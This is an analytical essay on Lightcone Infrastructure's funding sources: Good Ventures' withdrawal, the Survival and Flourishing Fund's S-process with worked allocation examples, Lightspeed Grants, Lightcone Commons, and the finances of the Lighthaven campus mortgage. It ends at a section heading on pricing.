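Good Ventures had expanded when money felt almost unlimited, and Moskovitz thought he had wrongly treated everything else as unlimited too. He called energy, attention, stress and political influence "more finite than capital". His work in national politics already made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it enough to bear that. He had less conviction about insect welfare, and after long thought was still not convinced that he should fund it ahead of the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. The grants were small, but he preferred to leave them to someone who felt strongly about the subject.

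The size of a grant has little to do with how much trouble it is for the donor to understand and defend, so cutting 5% of the spending might remove much more than 5% of the trouble.

Habryka proposed that Moskovitz let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone helped with AI risk, or evaluate it himself if he had time. Moskovitz replied that he lacked the time. Good Ventures had first tried to deal with troublesome grants one at a time, but he found that his impression of a grant when he approved it was a poor guide to how he would feel about the results. He also wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough.

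The main client of a grantmaking adviser rarely admits this publicly, and the admission largely explains why the exclusion is so broad. A donor who cannot examine each project or rely on his adviser to do it has little choice but to rule out whole categories.

### The argument over decoupling

Decoupling means judging a claim separately from the other views and associations of the person who makes it. Suppose a statistician known for offensive opinions about immigrants finds an error in a vaccine trial. People who decouple would check the error and might invite him to give a talk about it. Others would refuse to host him because they think an invitation lends some respectability to his other views.

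Moskovitz agreed in principle that people should follow arguments to unpopular conclusions, but he objected to how rationalists practised this. It had come to seem to him like "a kind of purity test", in which the community welcomed people with the most extreme opinions so long as they held one view that was both true and unpopular. He thought rationalists made room for such people even at other groups' events. One reader suspected he meant Manifest, a forecasting conference criticised for its choice of speakers. Moskovitz wrote that he was tired of waking up to find that he had paid to give someone he loathed a platform.

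Habryka thought this misdescribed the community. He wrote that rationalists don't completely dismiss people on one topic because of their shunned opinions on another, but are very selective about whom they come to respect. He had found many LessWrong users despicable in some way, but saw his job as letting readers make up their own minds about them. He thought any platform that works properly will host some people its creators can't stand. Another commenter considered LessWrong not very provocative, and about on par with the EA Forum.

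The two men were partly talking about different things. Habryka was defending a way of evaluating arguments, while Moskovitz was complaining about the people the site attracted. A site's users can judge every argument on its merits and be slow to grant anyone lasting respect, and the site can still attract people whom most other venues turn away. Someone who only reads the site may accept that, but a donor who feels responsible for everyone on the platform probably won't.

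### A blacklist or a choice of priorities

Good Ventures had described its decision as cutting the number of causes it supported. Habryka argued that this was misleading, because a funder that leaves a cause would normally still support a grantee's work in its remaining causes, and Good Ventures did not intend to leave AI safety. He thought it was "blacklisting" certain methods, associations and conclusions among people who shared its aims. He considered this dangerous in a field as uncertain as AI risk, where researchers need to be free to reach unwelcome conclusions. Lightcone only wanted Good Ventures to judge it by its effect on AI risk, not to give it "carte blanche" (Moskovitz's phrase). Habryka added that if the rationalist community's structure was as flawed as Moskovitz believed, the flaws would show up in poor results.

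Moskovitz felt that Habryka was accusing him of lying, which Habryka denied. But Moskovitz conceded that Good Ventures had acted in "broad strokes", and said it had needed to because a narrower approach would not have removed enough of the areas causing problems. He preferred to forgo some value. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it seemed likely to do more good than harm.

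That settles most of the factual question in Habryka's favour. Good Ventures was excluding a community without first deciding that the community's work was ineffective. It is less clear that Moskovitz did anything wrong. Habryka's standard, that a grant should depend only on its expected effect, is close to the one effective altruists usually recommend. Moskovitz was claiming a donor's more ordinary right to refuse to support people he doesn't want to be associated with. He said he could not live by the stricter standard.

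### Whether other funders would step in

Moskovitz, EA's largest donor, hoped that rationalists would find donors who sincerely shared their outlook, especially on decoupling. He expected this to produce "a more coherent and robust rationality community" with fewer ties to the rest of EA's and Open Philanthropy's work.

Habryka also wanted a wider range of funders, and complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to create one. But he feared that dropping unconventional ideas would put off donors such as Tallinn and Buterin. Moskovitz suggested that Habryka might treat the episode as evidence of how these ideas looked to people whose support he needed, rather than conclude, as he seemed to have done, that those people were wrong. Habryka agreed that he should draw some such lesson, but was unsure how much weight to give it because he thought the combined work of Open Philanthropy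 and Good Ventures was, on the whole, quite bad for the world. He expected nearly all his readers to disagree with that assessment.

They also disagreed about whether new donors could give through Open Philanthropy. Berger said it was open to funding the abandoned areas if another donor appeared. Habryka doubted that its staff could advise such a donor without worrying about the effect on Moskovitz. He recommended that anyone bringing more than about $200 million set up a separate organisation and hire some of the staff away. Moskovitz replied that his power came from the lack of other funders, not from formal control. He was willing to leave Open Philanthropy's board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less.

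His offer would have changed who controlled Open Philanthropy but not who funded it. As long as Good Ventures supplied nearly all the money for a field, its refusal to fund work there would have much the same effect whether or not he sat on the board.

Other funders replaced some of the money lost elsewhere, but no foundation did so for Lightcone. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that lost support for its work on invertebrates, got a commitment from The Navigation Fund to sustain its insect research through 2026, though its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

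### Whether reputation was the motive

Early in the exchange, Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about anything that might harm their public reputation, or that was "weird" in ways that might burden them further. Moskovitz answered that this was basically right. Many readers took his answer as an admission that the decision was about public relations, and he withdrew it. He said he had read the second half of Habryka's sentence as going beyond reputation, and he complained that people kept ignoring his other reasons. Habryka said that he, too, had meant more than public relations, so by then their views were close.

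Habryka later put more weight on reputation as an explanation for the withdrawal. In April 2025, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton interviewed him for the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He mainly claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, a project had to be good and its reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

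The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided, and Habryka was unhappy about that as well. Open Philanthropy declined the hosts' invitation to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts linked to and read aloud at the end.

Muehlhauser had already disputed a related claim by Habryka, that Open Philanthropy would fund no policy work even slightly right of centre. He acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, but wrote that the restriction was far narrower than Habryka described and that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors. Habryka replied that these donors hardly mattered, because Good Ventures provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said that this was untrue, particularly of his own team, which worked on AI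 policy, and Habryka admitted that he knew much less about that area. Habryka was right that a restriction existed but seems to have overstated it, which is a reason for some caution about his account of the motive.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* argued that concern for reputation was too simple an explanation for the withdrawal and made Moskovitz look worse than he deserved. The commenter tentatively inferred other reasons from Moskovitz's remarks. He might have felt morally responsible for keeping his money away from harmful projects but not trusted Open Philanthropy to identify them. He also seemed to find it draining to answer for work he had no time to examine, and he hoped new funders would share that burden as well as the cost. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the broad picture, and was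 uncomfortable with what his own statements implied.

An EA Forum user gave a more purely moral explanation, that Moskovitz considered some views in the rationalist community racist and did not want to support them. The user admitted knowing little about the background, but Moskovitz's complaint about paying for the platforms of people he loathed sounds more like disgust than worry about the press.

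Reputation was clearly one of Moskovitz's reasons, as he said himself, but his comments give about as much space to responsibility, limited attention and dislike of rationalist norms. His account is not conclusive, since a donor worried about his image would have good reason to cite other motives. But he could have protected his image better by saying nothing beyond Good Ventures' bland statement. Instead he told a critical audience that he distrusted his own advisers and was giving up work that might be valuable. An explanation based on reputation alone is therefore probably wrong.

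The timing also suggests that Moskovitz was not the only cause. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy told him after six months of delays that LessWrong was the only Lightcone project it would fund, and it made its exit grant for the other work in October 2023. This was eight months before Good Ventures' announcement. Moskovitz's concerns may already have been influencing Open Philanthropy's staff, or the staff may have had their own doubts about Lightcone's newer projects.

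If Moskovitz mainly feared bad publicity, a few years without controversy might have been enough for Lightcone to regain his support. If he objects to decoupling itself, Lightcone would have to change whom it is willing to host, but Habryka regards its openness about whom it hosts as a large part of LessWrong's purpose.

### The update of October 2025 and afterwards

Good Ventures reversed some of the exclusions after about sixteen months. On 1 October 2025, Berger reported that it was open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy, the study of humanity's long-term prospects. Berger did not think this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was increasingly working with other donors and wanted to hear about promising projects whether or not they suited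 Good Ventures.

He didn't mention rationalist community building, though his list was loose enough that it could have been among the smaller areas. Lightcone saw no benefit. In December 2025 Habryka wrote that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to Lightcone. He expected Lightcone to depend mainly on individual donors at least through 2026.

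Coefficient Giving could in principle have recommended Lightcone to one of its other donors, but it apparently did not. Habryka had predicted this in 2024, when he doubted that Coefficient Giving's staff could set Moskovitz's concerns aside. The same thing would have happened, though, if none of those donors wanted to fund a discussion forum and a conference venue.

Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving seems to have announced any change for rationalist community building in 2026. Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI early that year shows that he was still willing to fund an institution with rationalist origins, even one that Habryka had listed among those shut out of Open Philanthropy funding. But MIRI now mainly warns the public about AI, which it can do without giving a platform to people Moskovitz dislikes.

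## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants

After FTX collapsed and Good Ventures withdrew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was the only one of Lightcone's three big funders left. Nearly all of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn. Whether that money is separate from effective altruism depends on Tallinn, the people he asks for advice, and the groups he funds.

### Where the money comes from

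SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Andrew Critch helped set up. Critch also co-founded CFAR, so SFF's origins are largely rationalist.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants, and a funder then makes them. SFF takes applications, recruits outside evaluators called Recommenders, and publishes the results. A company it works with, Survival and Flourishing Corp, maintains the software. In 2024 the company advertised for an engineer at $250,000 to $350,000 a year, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

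Tallinn was the only funder in the main rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that is concerned with AI and other large risks, joined him in the second half of 2023, but the grants listed under its name come to only about $1.5 million.

| Year | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.9 million | Longterm Wiki |
| 2020 | $5.7 million | Longterm Wiki |
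| 2021 | $19.6 million | Longterm Wiki |
| 2022 | $22.4 million | Longterm Wiki |
| 2023 | $31.7 million | Longterm Wiki |
| 2024 | About $21.1 million | A tally of the main round |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | SFF's announcement |
| 2026 | $20–40 million | SFF's estimate before the round |

The figures up to 2023 are the least certain. Longterm Wiki labels them "revenue", though it drew on SFF's list of recommended grants. The 2023 figure looks about right, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) put the second half of that year alone at $21.29 million. Longterm Wiki also gives a total of $152 million up to 2025, about $15 million more than the sum of these yearly amounts. Grants outside the main rounds probably explain some of the difference.

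SFF expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025. It recommended $34.33 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and another $0.59 million had already gone out in early grants that turned out larger than the final recommendations. A fund with one donor can grow or shrink that quickly depending on his judgment.

About $29.4 million of the 2025 money, or 86%, went to work on AI. Some of the 89 organisations do several kinds of work, so this figure is the midpoint of a range from $28.2 million to $30.6 million. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million. The rest went to causes including fertility, longevity, forecasting and EA community building.

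For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a main round of $14 million to $28 million, with recommendations due from September. It also added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement", each worth $2 million to $4 million, with results due by the end of November.

### How the S-process divides the money

The "S" stands for simulation, because evaluators and funders can try out many ways of delegating the decision before they settle on one. The main steps are:

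1. Applicants first seek a Speculation Grant, a small early payment that guarantees them a place in the round. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the people who approve these.
2. Each evaluator states how valuable each further dollar to an applicant would be. The value normally falls as the applicant's most urgent needs are met.
3. The funder does the same for the evaluators, stating how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
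4. An algorithm gives the evaluators turns. On each turn, an evaluator's money goes to whichever applicant that evaluator values most, given what the applicant has already received.
5. The evaluators discuss their disagreements, revise their numbers and run the algorithm again. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a funder has $600,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $300,000. A forum, a laboratory and a policy institute apply for grants. Ana and Ben score how much good each successive $100,000 would do if given to each applicant.

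| Evaluator and applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: forum | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana: laboratory | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana: policy institute | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben: forum | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben: laboratory | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben: policy institute | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the forum, which she scored at 9. Ben scored the forum's next $100,000 at only 2, so he gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which he scored at 8. On the second turn, Ana gives to the forum again (8) and Ben gives to the policy institute (7). On the third, Ana gives the forum its last $100,000 (6) and Ben gives the laboratory its second (5). The forum ends up with $300,000, the laboratory with $200,000 and the policy institute with $100,000.

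Ben thought the forum's first $100,000 was well worth funding, but he gave it nothing because Ana had already paid for it. An applicant therefore needs only one enthusiastic evaluator to do well. SFF intends this, because it would rather fund grants that excite at least one evaluator than grants that everyone finds acceptable.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who has been an SFF evaluator four times, thinks the system rewards honesty well enough. He writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators could game it somewhat, but that it would be obvious if they did. He is more worried about the workload. The 2026 evaluators had more than 200 applications, and each evaluator had a nominal 30 hours for the work. He has sometimes spent several times that.

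The funder's weights can matter as much as the evaluators' scores. In 2025 SFF ran a Main Track with six evaluators and specialised Fairness and Freedom Tracks with three each. It expected the Freedom Track's evaluators to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, about 41% of the total. The Fairness Track's evaluators directed $1.8 million. Tallinn can have a great deal of control over where the money goes without choosing individual grants.

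### What a recusal costs

Now suppose Ana is a close friend of the forum's director, so she has to recuse herself from judging it. She still directs $300,000, but none of it can go to the forum.

Ana's first choice is now the laboratory, at 7. Ben chooses the policy institute, also at 7. Ana gives the laboratory its second $100,000, at 4. Nobody has funded the forum yet, so Ben gives it $100,000, at 6. Ana then chooses the policy institute, at 3, and Ben gives the laboratory its third $100,000, also at 3.

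| Applicant | Ana judges the forum | Ana recuses herself |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Laboratory | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Policy institute | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The forum loses two thirds of its money, and both of its competitors gain. It would have lost all of its money if Ben had thought it worthless, and none if he had been as keen on it as Ana.

This is the basis of Habryka's complaint that about half of SFF's evaluators have had to recuse themselves from judging Lightcone. The people most likely to be enthusiastic about LessWrong and Lighthaven are heavy users, and many of them are friends with the staff. SFF's system rewards having one strong supporter, so the recused evaluators tend to be the ones who would have helped Lightcone most.

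The loss may be less than half of Lightcone's funding, because the remaining evaluators can make up some of the difference, as Ben did. How much they make up depends on what they think of Lightcone. SFF's 2025 announcement doesn't list recusals, so outsiders can't work out the amount. The recusal rule is justified because without it, Habryka's friends could direct Tallinn's money to him using software that his own team helped build.

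MIRI's 2025 grant may be a real example of the same effect. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were two of the six Main Track evaluators and presumably could not judge their own employer. The Main Track supplied only $46,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI, most of it as a matching grant. The Freedom Track, where Mowshowitz was an evaluator, supplied the other $1,561,000. The remaining Main Track evaluators may have been unimpressed by MIRI or seen that others were already funding it.

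Lightcone, by contrast, got $1,245,000 of its $1,311,000 from the Main Track, so at least one evaluator there must have been able to judge it and thought well of it. But Tallinn was withholding half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone, to recover his advance for the FTX settlement.

### Lightspeed Grants

Habryka's team at Lightcone also helped develop the S-process software, along with Critch, Survival and Flourishing Corp and others. By 2026, SFF and Lightspeed Grants had used it to distribute more than $100 million, according to Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*.

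Lightcone opened its own grant programme, Lightspeed Grants, in the summer of 2023. It used much the same procedure as SFF but promised answers within 60 days. Habryka explained in *Launching Lightspeed Grants apply by July 6th* that applicants who needed money sooner could get it from SFF's Speculation Grant budgets. He wanted to fund projects with a chance of substantially improving humanity's long-term future.

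The programme received about 600 requests for a total of around $150 million. Habryka thought $15 million to $20 million of that met the standard he had applied in earlier SFF and Long-Term Future Fund rounds, and that more time would have revealed another $5 million to $10 million. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants. Many were small, such as $2,200 for a podcast on AI risk, but they also included $404,200 for a project on AI safety litigation and $472,577 for FAR AI, a research nonprofit.

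Habryka's larger aim was to build a way for donors other than Tallinn to give through the S-process. The first round did little to achieve this, since Tallinn was the largest funder of both Lightspeed and SFF. The two programmes also had similar applicants, and SFF waited for Lightspeed's decisions before setting its own amounts so that they would not overfund the same groups. An EA Forum user who read the launch announcement was "super confused" about how the programmes differed.

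Lightspeed Grants did not run a second round. Habryka says he stopped working on it in large part because Open Philanthropy had cut off funding for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong.

### Whether Open Philanthropy discouraged the work

Habryka went further in the 2024 debate over Good Ventures' withdrawal, writing that Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them had discouraged his work on SFF and Lightspeed for years, both openly and by implication. During his last funding request, he got the strong impression that they considered it a waste of time and money. He had asked them to pay for development and operations, not for money to give away. By his account, they turned him down without asking what it would cost.

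Tallinn was the more natural funder, since the software existed mainly to help him give away his money. Habryka largely accepted this, calling it "not a crazy decision" for Open Philanthropy to think Tallinn better placed to fund the work. He said the discouragement had done more harm than the refusal.

The refusal is well documented, since Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records the exit grant. The discouragement is harder to assess because the only evidence is Habryka's memory of private conversations.

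The argument about Tallinn is also stronger for SFF than for Lightspeed. Tallinn had good reason to pay for a tool that improved his own giving, but a tool for attracting other donors would have benefited the whole field, including Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, which would have had less to fund on its own.

Moskovitz seems to have agreed. He told Habryka that he felt "quite aligned with you spiritually" on the need for more funders, and was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka from looking for them. He accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He had thought a wider range of funders was developing when FTX arrived, and became fixated on the problem again once FTX was gone.

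### SFF's ties to effective altruism

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) shares some people with EA. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six evaluators, including Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with both rationalists and effective altruists. Among the nine evaluators named in 2025, the clearest institutional ties were to MIRI, through Bourgon and Soares. Others came from quite different parts of AI, such as Irene Solaiman, who worked on policy at the AI company Hugging Face. SFF lets evaluators stay anonymous, as six did in 2024 and three in 2025, so some of them may have had undisclosed EA ties.

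SFF also funds some of the movement's central organisations, though the amounts have fallen.

| Recipient | Second half of 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $405,000 | $117,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $761,659 | Not listed |
| 80,000 Hours | $12,000 | Not listed |
| Total | About $1.18 million | $117,000 |
| Share of all recommendations | 6% | 0.3% |

The 2023 amounts include Lightspeed's recommendations. Lightspeed supplied all of the Centre for Effective Altruism's share of these, which was for its events, online and community health teams. The online team runs the EA Forum, so Lightcone's grant programme recommended money for a site built on Lightcone's code.

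This narrow list leaves out, among others, Rethink Priorities, which has close ties to EA and was due to receive about $1.1 million in 2025 for two of its own teams and two projects it hosted. SFF also recommended $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI and $919,000 for FAR AI, both of which have received Open Philanthropy grants. In AI safety, Tallinn and Moskovitz often fund the same organisations.

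Other grants are for causes not usually associated with EA. In 2025 SFF recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right technology think tank, and $220,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, which opposes ageing and death. In 2023 it recommended $24,000 for the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for legal rights for nature. Habryka describes Tallinn's giving as "a very intellectually diverse approach", in which Tallinn finds people he respects with different outlooks and gives them a lot of freedom. Most of the money still goes towards making superintelligent AI safe.

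Tallinn has said little in public that would settle whether he is an effective altruist. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back in November 2023, Tallinn said the crisis showed how fragile voluntary governance is when it rests on EA motives, and that the world shouldn't rely on it. Plenty of the movement's members made similar criticisms, so the remark doesn't show that he is an outsider, though it sounds like one's assessment.

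Tallinn's methods are closer to EA than his range of causes is. They involve comparing what the next dollar would achieve at each organisation, as GiveWell was set up to do. But he was funding MIRI in 2010, before the EA movement had a name, so he can't have needed EA to convince him that AI was important.

The best evidence that SFF is a separate source of money is that it recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone in 2025, after Good Ventures had withdrawn and ruled out funding the rationalist community as a whole. Both funders support AI safety and knew Lightcone well. A fund that followed the movement's largest donor would probably have become more cautious.

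Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes may be less separate financially. Austin Chen, who works on funding for AI safety projects, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) what would happen to the field if the leading AI companies lost most of their value. He suspects that both men are "pretty leveraged into AI". If he is right, a crash could shrink their giving at the same time, and Lightcone could not count on one to make up for the other.

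SFF has tried to make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn. About $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations, or 28%, were matching grants, which recipients can claim only by raising money elsewhere. It also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of grants that its evaluators would make if other donors supplied more money.

### Lightcone's role in other funds

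Habryka has for years helped to distribute other people's money, much of it from EA sources. He puts the total at more than $150 million, given through SFF, Lightspeed, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. The last two are closely connected, since Caleb Parikh runs both.

The Long-Term Future Fund was coming to rely on large donors. In its grant report *December 2021*, one of the fund's managers guessed that small donors could no longer support its work. When SFF and Lightspeed later recommended money for the fund, Tallinn was partly funding an EA fund that Habryka helped manage.

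Lightcone also receives grants on behalf of projects that have no charity of their own. In 2025 SFF named it as the receiving charity for four of them, including AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies. The four were due to get about $1.2 million in total, almost as much as Lightcone itself was. Readers of Lightcone's accounts need to separate this money from its own income.

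In July 2026 Lightcone tried again to open the S-process to other donors. Its new platform, Lightcone Commons, lets anyone giving at least $100,000 a year follow the advice of chosen evaluators or fund projects directly. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. For example, if one is giving $4 million and the other $1 million, and both want a project to get $100,000, the first pays $80,000 and the second $20,000.

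Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, gave a tentative list of funders for the first round.

| Funder | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others give $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $5 million together |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | About $300,000 together |

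Moskovitz also planned to give $10 million over the first year if the round went well, although two years earlier he had written that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community. The money would go through a platform that Habryka runs, with Habryka, Yudkowsky and Soares among the evaluators.

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because each funder on Lightcone Commons keeps full control of his own money and nobody can block anyone else's grants. Moskovitz can therefore leave projects he dislikes for Tallinn to fund, which is roughly what he had hoped for in 2024. Funding projects through Lightcone is also different from funding Lightcone itself. But EA's largest donor was still willing to rely on a rationalist institution to help him find projects.

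The platform has since completed its first round. It has also started taking applications for at least one other donor, the Epistemics Fund, which the research nonprofit Ought sponsors, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

A reader of Mowshowitz's announcement asked whether Lightcone was a strange choice to coordinate other people's giving when it seemed to be in danger of going bankrupt every year. The platform's fees might help Lightcone's finances. Lightcone receives 3% of what funders give and the evaluators receive another 2%, with discounts for the largest donors. At the full rate, a $20 million round would bring Lightcone $600,000. Four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million, more than the roughly $2 million in donations it needed to keep going through 2026, though running the platform will use up some of the fees.

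Fees would be more dependable than annual appeals only if the funders stayed, and they can leave after any round. Tallinn and Moskovitz supply about 60% of the money on the tentative list.

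## Lighthaven's revenue, mortgage and customers

Lighthaven already brings in far more than Lightcone Commons, which may earn useful fees in time. Customers paid Lighthaven about $3.2 million in 2025, slightly more than Lightcone received in donations that year. This revenue doesn't depend on any foundation approving of LessWrong, so it is probably Lightcone's best claim to financial independence. But the campus has a $20 million mortgage, and one customer supplied more than a third of the 2025 revenue.

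### From the Rose Garden Inn to Lighthaven

The campus used to be the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel with several buildings. It wasn't on the market, but according to *Lighthaven DC*, a 2026 LessWrong post about creating a similar venue in Washington, Lightcone picked out possible sites from satellite pictures and approached the hotel's owners. The site already had commercial zoning, a hotel licence and a history of events, so Lightcone could use it as a venue without changing its legal status. A residential site would have needed a Berkeley city council vote, which would have added at least a year and might have gone against the project.

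Lightcone paid $16.5 million for the hotel and about $6 million to renovate it. Habryka has also put the renovation at $7 million to $8 million, but that includes $1.2 million for a neighbouring property, so the two figures roughly agree. Water damage and mould made the work more expensive than he had expected. Construction took the team a year, according to a comment on a post originally titled *Lighthaven East*. The team filled the campus with small nooks because Habryka wanted people at conferences to talk in groups of two to six instead of crowding into hallways.

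Tallinn's company lent $20 million, which covered Lighthaven's whole purchase price and $3.5 million of the renovation. Most of another $3 million came from SFF and Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder. Habryka believes nobody would have taken the risk without the optimism of the FTX period. He didn't design Lighthaven to break even, and originally expected to need about $1 million a year in donations to keep it open.

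### The owner and the lender

Online accounts disagree about who owns the campus. Habryka caused some of the confusion by writing that one of Tallinn's companies owned all the equity in Lighthaven, but CFAR reported the property on its tax returns for 2022 to 2024.

According to *Lighthaven DC*, the hotel's owner is Lighthaven LLC, which belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure. CFAR's tax returns are consistent with this, because Lightcone was legally a CFAR project when it bought the hotel. The lender is Tallinn's company, Slimrock Investments of Singapore. *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, a question on LessWrong, noted that county records connected Slimrock to the purchase through an "assignment of rents", a common feature of property loans. FTX's lawyers later described the same loan in their lawsuit. Slimrock had lent more than the purchase price, so Habryka probably meant that nearly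 all of the property's value was owed to Tallinn.

The $1 million Lightcone pays each year seems to be interest, which does not reduce what it owes on the campus. Habryka and *Lighthaven DC* both call the payments interest, and *Lighthaven DC* describes the loan as interest-only at 5%. It also gave the debt as $20 million in mid-2026, after Lightcone had made at least two payments. One critic has argued that the payments are instalments on an interest-free loan, which would be much better for Lightcone because it would own the campus free of debt after 20 years. But instalments would have reduced the debt to $18 million or less by mid-2026.

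Slimrock's security is a deed of trust, which works much like a mortgage. If Lightcone defaulted, Slimrock could normally force a sale and take what it was owed from the proceeds. The assignment of rents would also let it claim the money customers pay to use the campus.

A forced sale might not repay the loan. In late 2024 Habryka guessed that most buyers would turn the campus back into an ordinary hotel and pay about $15 million. He thought $20 million was a more reasonable estimate, because someone else could also run it as a conference venue. At the lower price Slimrock would lose $5 million, and at either price Lightcone would receive nothing. So if Lightcone closed and sold Lighthaven, as Habryka has said it would if a fundraiser failed, the sale probably wouldn't provide money to keep LessWrong running. Lightcone could raise some money by selling the neighbouring property, which is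 worth about $1 million and has no mortgage.

Slimrock has good financial reasons to be patient with a borrower in trouble, and so far it has been. When Lightcone couldn't easily make its November 2024 payment, Slimrock agreed to wait until March 2025. Lightcone needed that extension, and only Slimrock could grant it. Tallinn has no vote on Lightcone's board, but his influence would be greatest in a year when Lightcone was short of money.

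### Plans and results

Lightcone Infrastructure published its forecasts for Lighthaven with the 2024 result and reported on 2025 a year later. The table's figures are in millions of dollars, and interest is listed under the year it fell due.

| Year | Revenue | Running costs | Interest | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, planned | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 2024, result | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
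| 2025, first plan | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 2025, revised forecast | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2025, result | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

Demand was much stronger than Habryka had expected, and revenue in 2024 was 80% above plan even though the campus was out of operation for a substantial part of the year. Running costs were also $800,000 above plan, so the loss was exactly what he had predicted.

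Habryka thought he could host more events in 2025 without spending more, because he saw a lot of waste to cut and some of the 2024 costs would not recur. Revenue beat his revised forecast by $600,000, but running costs exceeded it by $1 million. Lighthaven had about $600,000 left after running costs, which covered 60% of the interest. Donors paid the other $400,000.

The 2025 costs include around $300,000 of property tax. Lightcone applied for an exemption in about late 2024, and Habryka expected a decision to take two to three years. If the exemption is granted, Lightcone will get back the tax it paid while waiting, and the 2025 loss will shrink to about $100,000.

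The tax probably also explains why *Lighthaven DC* gives a higher operating profit for 2025, roughly $850,000 on revenue of $3.25 million. The difference from Habryka's figures is about $250,000, close to the amount of the tax.

Lighthaven's chance of covering its interest from profit in 2026 depends heavily on a tax decision. *Lighthaven DC* forecasts that revenue of $3.5 million that year will produce enough profit to pay all the interest. If profit starts at $850,000, Lighthaven would need to keep $150,000 of the extra $250,000 in revenue, which is plausible for a venue with mostly fixed costs. If profit starts at $600,000, it would need $400,000 more profit from the same extra revenue, which is impossible unless it also cuts costs.

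The revenue projection may also be a little high. In December 2025 Habryka expected revenue to be only $100,000 to $200,000 higher than in 2025, and *Lighthaven DC* itself says bookings for autumn 2026 were sparse.

### How Lightcone paid the overdue interest

Because of the delay, Lightcone had to pay two years' interest in 2025, totalling $2 million. It had included the overdue payment in its appeal for $3 million at the end of 2024, but raised only a little over $2 million. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 made up the difference. Without them, Lightcone would have tried to borrow against the neighbouring property, though commercial lenders were offering it poor rates.

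EA money therefore helped pay the interest on Lighthaven's mortgage after Good Ventures withdrew. The support was fairly modest, but it came when Lightcone's other options were expensive.

Tallinn supplies most of SFF's funds and owns the company that received Lightcone's interest payments, so some of the SFF money returned to him. Because he was still recovering his FTX advance, he would have paid at most about $655,000 in cash toward the amount SFF recommended for Lightcone in 2025. Lightcone paid his company about three times as much in interest that year.

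The loan could still be a good deal for Lightcone. It got $20 million at 5% for a project that few banks would have financed, from a lender who let it pay late. But in 2025, while Tallinn was subsidising Lightcone, other donors' money was also helping to pay his company.

### How Lighthaven sets its prices

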